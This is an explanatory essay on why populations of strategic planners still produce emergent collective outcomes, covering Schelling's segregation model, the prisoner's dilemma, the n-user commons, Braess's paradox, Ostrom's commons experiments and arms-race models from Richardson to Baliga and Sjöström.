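# Why populations of strategic planners still generate emergent collective outcomes

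## What does it mean to call an outcome emergent when every participant plans?

An emergent outcome is a pattern across a whole population that no participant aimed at and that arises from how participants interact. Examples include languages, market prices, traffic jams and arms races. Physicists and biologists study such patterns in systems whose parts have no plans. The patterns that social theorists study are harder to explain because they arise among people who think ahead, and we would expect anyone who can see a bad result coming to avoid it.

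Holiday cards are a small example. People send them to those they expect to get one from, so each sender acts sensibly on a forecast about somebody else. Yet everybody hates the custom and no individual can break the cycle, according to *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture slides that takes the example from the economist Thomas Schelling.

The senders are strategic planners, meaning actors that choose by predicting the results of their options, including how others will respond. Firms, governments and some software systems are too. A rule-following component, such as a thermostat, reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule and does not model the other parts of the system. Many real actors fall in between (a driver plans the route and brakes by reflex), so the choice of term often depends on how much of the actor's behaviour the modeller needs to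 capture.

Whether an outcome counts as emergent depends only on what the participants were aiming at, not on what they knew or could have done about it. Discussions of "unintended consequences" often confuse these questions. An outcome may be unintended even when people understand how it comes about. A shopper who buys coffee pushes its price up very slightly without intending to, and may know perfectly well that demand moves prices. An outcome may also be unforeseen, in which case better information or more careful thought could in principle have revealed it. Or everybody may have foreseen it but been unable to stop it alone, as with the card senders. Better forecasting can help a great deal with unforeseen outcomes, but it does very little for card senders who already know what will happen next December and would offend relatives by stopping.

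### Ferguson, Merton and Hayek on unintended order

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the Scottish Enlightenment philosopher Adam Ferguson. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the first person to claim a field and leave it to heirs did not realize that this laid the foundation of civil law.

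Ferguson gave two different explanations for this. The first is that the multitude takes every step without seeing the future, even in enlightened ages. The second is that people like to make plans, but anyone who makes them for others meets "an opponent in every person" who has plans of their own. Ferguson put more weight on blindness to the future, but the collision of plans matters more for strategic planners because it would continue even if everyone saw clearly.

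*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, lists five causes of consequences that people fail to anticipate. Merton considered only action that involves motives and a choice between alternatives, which is close to planning. The first two causes are ignorance and error, which includes the habit of repeating what worked before. An immediate interest can also crowd out long-term ones, and a basic value can require an action regardless of its consequences. The fifth cause is the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that changes the behaviour it describes. In Merton's example, Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which made the forecast less accurate. A perfect forecaster would escape ignorance and error. But the list does not cover the card senders, because they anticipate the result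 and bring it about anyway.

According to *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order*, the economist Friedrich Hayek shortened Ferguson's phrase for the title of his 1967 essay, *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design*. In the essay, he complained that European thought had inherited from the Greeks a habit of sorting everything into the natural and the artificial, which leaves no room for things that people make without designing them.

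Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the dispute over economic planning is about whether planning is done by one authority for the whole economy or by many individuals. He described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons". On this view, the participants in a market make plans, but no single plan covers the whole market.

Order can arise without anyone arranging it. In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964, reprinted 1981), Hayek illustrates this with iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet. The filings act on one another and settle into a figure, and an observer can predict its general shape but not the place of each filing. People can also form such an order if their responses are alike in some respect. Hayek's example is that nearly everyone works for an income and prefers a larger one for the same effort. But Hayek, a famous advocate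 of free markets, adds that such a regularity does not by itself make the resulting order good. For a good order, people must also follow rules of morals and law, and somebody has to enforce some of those rules because each individual would gain by ignoring them. Calling an outcome "emergent" therefore does not imply that it is good.

### A model whose parts follow fixed rules

H. Peyton Young recalls in *Tipping Points* that by Schelling's time economists had largely set this tradition aside and worked with optimisation, high rationality and equilibrium. The model in Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) instead gives its agents almost no intelligence, and a reader can run it by hand in a few minutes.

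Schelling began with a row of 70 symbols, 35 stars and 35 zeros, ordered by a table of random numbers. Each symbol stands for a person, and each kind of symbol for a group. A person's neighbourhood consists of the four nearest people on either side, and everyone wants at least half of those eight neighbours to belong to their own group. In the starting row, 26 people were discontented. They took turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest spot where half the neighbours would belong to their own group. Anyone who had become content before their turn stayed put. Every move also changed the neighbourhoods that the mover left and entered, and by the end of the first round eight people who had been content no longer were. These eight moved in a second round, after which everybody was content.

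By that point the row consisted of six solid blocks, with 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 members. On average, 81.5% of people's neighbours belonged to their own group, although nobody had asked for more than half, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbour from the other group. A strict alternation of stars and zeros would have met everyone's demands equally well. Schelling then repeated the exercise in two dimensions, with 138 counters on a board of 208 squares. The average share of like neighbours rose from about half to roughly four-fifths. Moving the counters in a different order changed the map but left its general character much the same.

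Externalities drive the process. These are costs or benefits of an action that fall on others and that the actor does not count. In the model, as Zhang (2004) describes it, one person's move generates externalities that induce other people to move. Somebody who saw only the final row would probably conclude, wrongly, that its members strongly disliked the other group.

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can add up to an extreme pattern, but it is poor evidence about real cities. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and accepted that individual choice might matter less than either. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, praises the model but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America.

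The people in the row have preferences, but they are still rule-following components. Schelling wrote, "Nobody in this model anticipates the movements of others." Schelling's later book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), covers a wider range of what Schelling called "purposive, contingent behavior", in which people pursue aims and respond to what others do. The Athenarium blog post *Contingent behavior* discusses the book's example of a lecture hall. If listeners want to sit close to the speaker but not in front of everyone else, the audience may end up crowded at the back. Schelling remarked that how well people adapt to their social environment is a different matter from how satisfactory an environment they create together.

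### Two planners and a table of payoffs

Game theory makes that remark precise. A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of choices is for each player. For example, two farms that draw water from the same underground source can each pump lightly or heavily. In the table, the first number in each cell is farm A's profit for the season in thousands of dollars, and the second is farm B's.

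| | B pumps lightly | B pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A pumps lightly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A pumps heavily | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that serves an actor best, given what the others do. If B pumps lightly, A earns 3 by pumping lightly and 5 by pumping heavily. If B pumps heavily, A earns 0 by pumping lightly and 1 by pumping heavily. So heavy pumping is A's best response whatever B does, and the same arithmetic applies to B.

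A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per actor, from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The only cell that qualifies is the one where both farms pump heavily, because a farm that switches alone falls from 1 to 0. If both pump lightly, either can gain 2 by switching. If only one pumps lightly, it earns nothing and can gain 1 by switching. An outcome can be an equilibrium even if nobody likes it, as Schelling illustrated with the body of a hanged man, which is in equilibrium once it stops swinging. In this case, both farms end up with 1 when they could each have had 3.

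The loss comes from the externality. If A changes from light to heavy pumping while B pumps lightly, A gains 2 and B loses 3. If B then does the same, B gains 1 and A loses 4. Each farm counts its own gain but not the larger loss to its neighbor, so their joint profit falls from 6 to 5 and then to 2.

Game theorists call this arrangement of payoffs the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. It is the smallest example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each actor does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. Large groups can also settle into bad equilibria, sometimes with payoffs quite different from those of the prisoner's dilemma.

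Neither farmer has made a mistake. Their best responses stay the same even if the table is common knowledge, meaning that both farmers know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If they meet and promise each other to pump lightly, they face a commitment problem, which is the inability to make a promise believable because breaking it will later be profitable. A farmer who breaks the promise while the other keeps it earns 5 instead of 3.

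An institution, meaning the rules, monitoring and sanctions under which actors meet, can change the payoffs and therefore the result. Examples include quotas, market formats and treaties. If a water authority could detect heavy pumping and fined it more than 2, light pumping would become the best response in both columns, and the same two calculating farmers would earn 3 each. Repeated play may also help, since a farmer can respond to heavy pumping this season by pumping heavily in the next. The table describes a single season with no authority, so its result applies only to the extent that a real situation resembles those conditions.

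### Why planning seems to break the models

System-level reasoning means explaining or predicting outcomes from the structure of interaction rather than the aims of any one actor. It works for both the row of stars and zeros and the table of payoffs, but their parts are very different. Many models in complex-systems research, the study of how interacting parts produce collective behaviour, resemble the row because their parts follow fixed rules.

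That is the basis of an objection to using such models for advanced AI. A language-model agent is an AI system that uses a large language model to act over several steps towards a goal. Such an agent can read Schelling's paper, and if it were placed in the row, it could notice that blocks were forming, work out who would move next, and choose its own position accordingly. If enough members did this, the rule in the model would no longer describe them, and there would be no obvious reason to trust the model's predictions.

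Schelling wrote that the order of moves made little difference to his row of people unless they could anticipate outcomes and try to make the groups larger or smaller. With a small minority, foresight could also save people a long journey. A person might stop beside three others of the same group, knowing that a group of four would soon attract a fifth member. This would probably produce smaller and more frequent clusters, so planning here would change the pattern without removing it.

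Schelling also described a case in which foresight alone achieves nothing. Two groups live completely apart, though members of each would accept being a minority as long as it was not too small. Several families could create a mixed area by moving together. Every family may understand this completely, but unless they coordinate, Schelling wrote, "somebody has to move first and nobody will".

In the online dialogue *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, Habryka and Nora Ammann disagreed about how much this kind of awareness matters in economics. Ammann pointed out that economists are part of the system they are trying to predict. When the World Bank issues a forecast, for example, investment shifts in response. Habryka agreed the effect exists but doubted it is large, and argued that supply will equal demand whether or not people know about supply and demand.

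Whether a pattern survives once participants know about it probably varies from one pattern to another. A trader who learns that a share always rises on Fridays has a reason to buy it on Thursday, and once enough traders do so, the Friday rise disappears. A farmer who learns about the prisoner's dilemma has no new reason to pump less water. Each complex-systems model has to be checked separately to see whether its pattern would also survive, and it is not obvious why a pattern among unthinking parts should. Iron filings keep to their pattern because they can do nothing else, whereas planners would have to see the pattern, consider the alternatives, and each still find that keeping to it was the best response.

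## Why can every planner choose well and the group still lose?

Planning ahead does not prevent the loss for the two farms in the payoff table, but two users with two pumping rates are a crude model of a shared resource. If we let any number of users take any amount, we can calculate the size of the loss and how it grows with the number of users.

### A commons with n users

Suppose n users share a resource such as a pasture or a fishing ground. User i takes x_i units, and the group takes X units in total. Each unit is worth 120 − X after costs, so units lose value as the group takes more. User i therefore earns x_i(120 − X). The group earns X(120 − X), which peaks at 3,600 when X is 60.

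A single user i chooses only their own amount, x_i. If the others take Y in total, user i earns x_i(120 − Y − x_i), which is highest when x_i = (120 − Y)/2. Rearranging gives x_i = 120 − X. In equilibrium this holds for every user, so all n take the same amount and X = n(120 − X), which gives X = 120n/(n + 1).

| Users | Each takes | Total use | Total earnings | Each earns | Each would earn if total use were 60 |
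|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 400 | 720 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 100 | 327 |

All of this, including the final result, is common knowledge among the users. If one of five users in equilibrium cut back from 20 units to 19, that user would lose 1 and the other four would earn 80 more in total. Each user can work this out but still doesn't cut back, because the gain would go to the others.

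Being sure that the others will behave well doesn't help either. Suppose the five agree to take 12 units each, which would earn them 720 apiece. A user certain that the other four will keep the agreement does best by taking 36 units, which earns that user 1,296 and reduces the others' earnings to 432 each.

Planning prevents some of the loss. Users who ignored their own effect on the value of a unit would keep taking more until total use reached 120, where units are worth nothing and nobody earns anything. Planners stop earlier because each extra unit they take also lowers the value of their other units. Two planners together earn 3,200 of the possible 3,600. Eleven earn less than a third of the possible total, and a hundred earn only about 141, because each user bears a smaller share of the damage as the group grows.

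*Worst-case Equilibria*, by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou, distinguishes between losses caused by a lack of information, a lack of computing power, and a lack of coordination. Cleverer users with better data could remove the first two kinds of loss, but the loss in the table comes entirely from a lack of coordination.

### A new road that makes every trip longer

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which an extra road slows everybody down. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, 2,000 to each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 =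 65 minutes.

The authorities then open a link from A to B that takes almost no time. The narrow road from Start to A takes 40 minutes even if all 4,000 drivers use it, which is less than the 45 minutes on the wide road to B. So everyone goes to A first, whatever the others do. The same reasoning applies at A, so everyone takes the link and then the narrow road from B to End. Every trip now takes 80 minutes, and a driver who goes back to an old route alone needs 85.

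A driver with a perfect traffic forecast would make the same choice, and might well have voted against building the link. The link could still help the group. By my arithmetic, the average trip would be shortest, at about 64.7 minutes, if 500 drivers used the link and the rest split equally between the old routes. But those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes while the others took 67.5, and nothing would stop the others from switching to the link.

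Computer scientists measure such losses with the price of anarchy. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) defines it as the value of a chosen measure, such as average travel time, in the worst equilibrium divided by its value in the best possible outcome. For the roads above, it is 80 divided by 64.7, or about 1.24.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that if the travel time on each road rises linearly with its traffic, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum, for a network of any size or shape. The theorem assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. A two-road network that the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920 reaches this limit. One road always takes an hour. The other takes an hour if everyone uses it, half an hour if half do, and so on in proportion. Nobody has a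 reason to choose the first road, so everyone spends an hour on the second. An even split would cut the average to 45 minutes.

The limit disappears when delays rise more steeply. In Sadler's *Environmental Networks* lecture slides, the time on Pigou's second road depends on a power of the share of drivers who use it. With the tenth power, the road is very fast until nearly everyone is on it. Sending about a fifth of the drivers along the slow road would cut the average trip to roughly 17 minutes, but in equilibrium it still takes an hour. With higher powers, the ratio of equilibrium time to optimal time can grow without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in their 2001 paper that, even then, drivers who choose for themselves spend no more time in total than optimal routing would need for twice as much traffic. That may be a reason for a road authority to build capacity instead of managing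 routes.

### What produces the loss and what removes it

All these examples have an externality, and the users choose separately, unable to bind themselves or one another. Removing either feature can change the result completely. A single owner of the commons would take 60 units, because the owner would bear all the damage. A fee can lead many users to the same total. With five users, each extra unit at the joint optimum reduces the other four users' combined payoff by 48, so a fee of 48 per unit makes 12 units each the equilibrium. The users are better off only if they get the fee revenue back, which leaves each with the full 720.

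Tolls work the same way on roads. In the network with the link, a toll worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time on each narrow road would produce the best division of traffic. Closing the link would do nearly as well. Traffic around central Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. This fits Braess's example, although removing a road may also lead people to make fewer car trips. Contracts and institutions can change the payoffs in many other ways, as long as someone can set them up and enforce them.

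Some groups lose for a reason that is much easier to fix. In their 2007 chapter, Roughgarden and Tardos describe users who each choose a connection and split its cost equally with everyone else using it. If 100 firms use an old cable that costs 100 in total, each pays 1. A new cable would cost only 1.01 in total, but a firm that switched alone would pay all of it, so each firm stays. If they all switch, each pays about 0.01 and none wants to go back. This game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, and a single meeting might be enough to move the firms to the good one. The commons and the road network have no good equilibrium to move to, so an agreement there would work only if people kept it against their own interest.

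In other cases, planners who pursue their own interests also produce a good result for the group without outside help. If each computing job goes to the least crowded of several identical machines, the jobs spread out evenly, just as a central scheduler would arrange them. The drivers in Braess's network also split between the routes in the best possible way before the link opened.

Markets are the most important case, and the formula for the commons also describes a simple market. Let x_i be the amount that firm i brings to market at no cost, let X be the total, and let the price be 120 − X. A single seller supplies 60 units and earns 3,600. Eleven competing sellers supply 110 units and earn only 1,100 between them, but buyers get more goods at a price of 10 instead of 60. The usual measure adds the buyers' gains to the sellers' earnings, and this total rises from 5,400 to 7,150, out of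 a possible 7,200. Whether the group loses therefore depends on whether we count the buyers. When a fishing fleet fishes until its earnings are gone, there is no such offsetting gain if it also leaves fewer fish for later buyers.

### Fishing grounds and pastures

The economists Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott usually get credit for first stating the conventional theory of the commons (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990). The theory began with fieldwork in the summer of 1951, when the Canadian government employed Gordon to survey the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). Gordon found that lobster landings had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had increased substantially. Too many people were dividing up the same catch, and their wages were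 low.

The explanation came in two articles. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most overfishing to the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent here means the value of the catch minus the cost of fishing. People join a fishery if the average boat earns more than a boat costs to run. Part of each newcomer's catch would otherwise have gone to other boats, but newcomers don't consider that loss when they decide to join. People therefore keep joining until the average boat only covers its costs, which leaves no rent.

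In Gordon's equations, the fish population P falls as the catch L rises, so P = a − bL. The catch depends on the population and on the fishing effort E, so L = cEP. Effort costs q per unit, and the fishermen's net revenue is L − qE. For illustration, I set a = 100, b = 1, c = 0.01 and q = 0.25. Net revenue is then highest at 100 units of effort, when the catch is worth 50 and costs 25. Under open access, effort rises to 300 units, when the catch is worth 75 and costs 75. Tripling the effort increases the catch by only half and eliminates the profit of 25.

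In these equations more effort always lands more fish, so they can describe an economic loss but not a collapse. Parent and colleagues found that the biological side of the model was underdeveloped, and that the biologist Milner Schaefer gave it a proper basis three years later. The lobster survey is also weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since other things may have held landings down while the fleet grew. Still, landings stagnated as the number of traps and fishermen increased, which is what we would expect from Gordon's theory.

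The famous version of this argument is by the biologist Hardin, in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 essay in *Science*. Hardin describes a pasture that is open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from the extra overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore adds another animal, and then another. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". He credited the idea to William Forster Lloyd, who described it in an 1833 pamphlet.

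Hardin overstates the problem when he says that the system compels each herdsman to enlarge the herd without limit. In the n-user commons, the gain from another unit shrinks as use rises, and users stop when it reaches zero, though by then they have gone much too far. Hardin also blames psychological denial and hopes that education will counteract it. Education would help people who do not understand what they are doing to the pasture, but by Hardin's own arithmetic, a herdsman who understands this still comes out ahead by adding an animal.

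Economists have objected to Hardin's diagnosis as well. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay widely influential but conceptually flawed, because Hardin blames the exercise of free will in a world of limited capacity and so leans towards coercive remedies. Gordon had blamed the lack of property rights over the fish, and his argument led to tradable quotas, under which fishermen own shares of the catch. But Hardin's options for overcrowded national parks included selling them and auctioning the right to enter, so the two positions partly overlap.

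### Users who govern a commons themselves

Gordon's fishermen and Hardin's herdsmen never hold a meeting. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying people who did meet. In one of her early cases, water producers in California were pumping so much from a coastal groundwater basin that seawater was seeping in. They were in much the same position as the two farms, but with many more players. The producers met every month in a private association, faced each other in court, and went to the legislature and eventually to the voters to set up a special district to replenish the basin.

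Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, writes that the conventional theory assumes users are all alike, know everything relevant, and care about short-term profit. It also assumes that they do not communicate or try to change the rules, and that anyone may join them. Many real commons do not fit this description, and she cites substantial evidence that users often govern them. Few do so without any outside help, because local or national authorities nearly always make some of the rules. The California producers, for example, relied on courts and legislators.

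In field cases, it is hard to separate the effects of talking, fines, and a long history of living side by side. Ostrom and her colleagues therefore built a commons in the laboratory. Eight people received either 10 or 25 tokens in each round and divided them between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return fell as the group put more in. They could not talk. The group would earn most by putting 36 tokens into the shared investment, but in equilibrium each person puts in 8, for a total of 64. The experiment has the same structure as the n-user commons, where eight users in equilibrium earn 39.5% of the optimum, which Ostrom gives as 39%.

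Groups invested far too much. The average came close to the equilibrium in the 10-token sessions and approached it in later rounds of the 25-token sessions. But hardly any individual played the equilibrium strategy, and in many sessions nobody did. So the theory roughly predicted the group's behavior but not that of its members. This is encouraging for system-level reasoning, because a prediction of the total can still hold despite some errors about individuals if they cancel out.

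The experimenters then changed the rules. The table gives the results for groups with 25 tokens per person, as a percentage of the best possible yield.

| Rules | Yield | Yield after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | no fines |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | no fines |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | no fines |
| One discussion, fines set up by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
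| A discussion, then a vote by the group to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

In standard game theory, the discussions should have made no difference, because nobody enforced the agreements and each person decided anonymously. The number of rounds was also finite. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so everyone should invest the equilibrium amount. If everyone expects that, the same reasoning applies to the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. Yet people made promises and mostly kept them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) present this work in *Covenants with and without a Sword* as a challenge to the common assumption that people who are strongly tempted to break a commitment cannot make it credible without an outside enforcer.

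Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir tested whether the discussions helped only by letting people work out the best total. Moir simply told participants which joint strategy would earn the group the most. They invested differently in the next round, then went back to their old behaviour. This is probably the most direct human evidence that knowing the solution is not enough. On Ostrom's account, discussion adds an explicit agreement, some trust, and the chance to scold the group when somebody has cheated.

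Fines alone did not reliably solve the problem. People who could fine one another but not talk imposed far more fines than the theory predicted, and some of them seem to have been retaliating against whoever they thought had fined them. The cost of the fines cancelled out their benefit. The best result, 90% after all costs, came from groups that chose to adopt fines, and those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with.

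Ostrom's findings refute the claim that people who share a resource are bound to ruin it unless a government takes it over or somebody buys it. Hardin himself later narrowed the claim in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, where he predicts ruin only for a commons that nobody manages. Ostrom's findings also count against any theory in which people care only about their own payoffs and treat promises as empty.

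They do not change the derivation of the n-user commons. When laboratory participants could not talk, they overused the resource about as badly as the equation implies, or worse. Ostrom thought these conditions roughly resembled those of large, unorganised groups exploiting an international commons, such as the open ocean. Her successful laboratory groups had eight members who met face to face, had equal endowments and saw the results of every round. It is hard to know how far such results apply to thousands of users who never meet, or to AI systems, whose behaviour in a commons is a separate empirical question. The field record may also slightly overstate how well self-government works, since a commons that collapsed early is less likely to have left an association to study.

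Groups also did worse when each person had 25 tokens instead of 10, even though the equilibrium is 8 tokens per person in both cases. Ostrom compares them under two sets of rules. Without talking, groups with 25 tokens per person reached 21% of the optimum, against 34% for groups with 10. With a discussion before every round, they reached 73%, against 99%. Ostrom likens the groups with 10 tokens to farmers who cut trees with handsaws and the groups with 25 to farmers with chain saws. Both could agree on how many trees to cut, but farmers with chain saws had more to gain by breaking the agreement, and more of them broke it.

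## Why do rivals who would rather not race still race?

Each user of a commons wants more of the resource than it could sustain if everyone took as much. Two governments in an arms race, by contrast, might both prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. The best-known equations for such a race include no planning, so they are a useful baseline for studying what planning changes.

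### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later researchers made of them. If x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

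dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The fatigue coefficients, α and β, measure how much the burden of a country's own arms restrains its buildup. The grievances, g and h, are positive if a country is dissatisfied with the other and negative if it is content.

If αβ is greater than kl, fatigue outweighs reaction and both countries settle at fixed levels of arms. If αβ is smaller than kl, any departure from the balance point grows. The table shows the arms held by each of two identical countries in yearly steps.

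| Reaction | Fatigue | Grievance | Start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 93 | 211 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −5 | 60 | 61 | 66 | 76 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −5 | 40 | 39 | 34 | 24 |

In the top row, arms level off at 50. In the next row, the countries react more strongly and arms grow without limit. In the last two rows, the countries are content with each other, yet they race if their arms start above 50 and disarm if they start below it. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that much of what people condemn as aggressive intentions is really defensiveness.

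The countries in these equations are rule-following components. Richardson himself said, in a remark Smith quotes, that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### The build-up before 1914

Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of the two continental alliances before the First World War. The figures are in millions of pounds.

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
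|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |

Richardson assumed that the alliances had the same reaction and fatigue coefficients, in which case the yearly rise in their total spending should be a linear function of the total. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.73 per year and gives no rise when the total is about £195 million. Between 1911 and 1912, when the average total was about £227 million, the line gives a rise of £23.2 million, and the actual rise was £23.8 million. The other three points lie almost as close to the line. Richardson took this to mean that goodwill between the alliances, which he measured by their trade, could have offset £195 million of defence spending, but they were already spending £199 million in 1909.

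The fit is less impressive than it looks, because a line with two adjustable numbers was fitted to only four points. The separate budgets fit worse. Under the same assumptions, the gap between the alliances' budgets should have approached a fixed value in smaller and smaller steps, but it widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, and narrowed by 6.9 in the last year.

Smith adds that other causes could produce the same exponential growth, such as an arms industry that lobbies its own government or a third country that alarms both sides. Most surveys of the statistical work find little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit such equations better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. People who stop to think might well change their rule for responding to a rival once the weapons change.

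### Security for one side and danger for the other

The strategic version of this problem is usually called the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines it as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do this could also threaten German trade and colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct, because the British often overlooked how much German property overseas their own fleet could seize.

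Jervis compares the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which each of them likes best. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. For governments, the best outcome is that nobody arms, and the worst is to be unarmed when the rival arms. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both Nash equilibria, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual arming is.

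Planners can also fail to consider the better equilibrium. A British army memo of 1903, which Jervis reprints, considered a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. The memo recommended building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

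A race that neither rival wants looks like a mistake that better advice would correct. Two governments in a pure stag hunt might need only one meeting to avoid it, like the firms that shared an old cable. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it farfetched that two states would fail to reach the good outcome if coordination were their only problem.

Fearon asks why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such a bargain exists under very broad conditions, so a good explanation of war must include what prevents the two sides from reaching it.

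Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is that states have private information and a reason to lie about it. If each state is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but a state that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and one that plans a surprise has a reason to hide it. Before the war of 1904–05, Japan could not convince Russia that its forces were good just by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

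The other answer is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise to be moderate later, but once it is strong it will benefit from demanding more. Its declining rival may therefore attack now, even if the two agree about their relative strength. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, whether or not it expects to be attacked.

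### How a small doubt can unravel restraint

Private information, which Fearon used to explain wars, can also prevent cooperation in a stag hunt over weapons. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) analyse two governments that decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. Each government has its own cost of building, c, which only it knows and which may include political costs and benefits. A government without the weapon loses d if its rival has it. A government that builds alone gets µ − c.

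For example, let c be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, with d = 12 and µ = 1. A government with c below 1 builds no matter what its rival does. Each government has a 10% chance of being such a committed aggressor. All the others would prefer that neither side built.

If a government with c = 2 expects only committed aggressors to build, it loses 1.2 on average (a tenth of 12) by staying unarmed. Building costs it 2 but brings an expected gain of 0.9, for a net loss of 1.1. So it builds, although it wishes nobody would. The same calculation leads every government with c below 2.1 to build, which raises the chance of facing an armed rival from 10% to 21%. At 21%, building is the better choice for any c below 3.31. Repeating the calculation raises the cutoff to 4.64, 6.11, 7.72 and 9.49, and then past 10. Every government therefore builds, and this is the only equilibrium.

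With µ = 0.1, the chance of a committed aggressor is only 1%. The unravelling then takes 17 steps instead of 7, but the outcome is the same.

The planners reason through all of these steps before anyone builds anything. A government that stopped after the first step would build only if its cost was below 2.1. So a government whose cost is 5 builds because it has thought further ahead, and it would have held back if it had been a worse strategist.

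The process does not always run to the end, but it does if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c, where F(c) is the chance that a government's cost is below c. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the process stalls, because a government with a moderately high cost is unlikely to meet one. It also stalls if being caught unarmed is less harmful. In the example with µ = 1, lowering d from 12 to 6 stops the cutoff at 2, so only a fifth of governments build. Jervis similarly argued that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, so states that are hard to conquer can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

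### When talk helps

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which unenforceable messages between governments carry information. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so we would expect even those that intend to build weapons to claim to be peaceful.

Before deciding whether to arm, each government calls itself either a dove or a hawk. Governments with high arming costs say "dove" and mean it. Those with the lowest costs also say "dove", so that they can arm against a trusting rival. Governments with costs just above these say "hawk", because they most want to know what the rival will do and match it. If both say "hawk", neither arms, since each has revealed that it is not a committed aggressor. If the messages differ, both arm. If both say "dove", the high-cost governments stay unarmed and accept a small risk of betrayal. They can accept it because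 the hawks have identified themselves, which removes a group whose likely arming would have kept the fear spreading.

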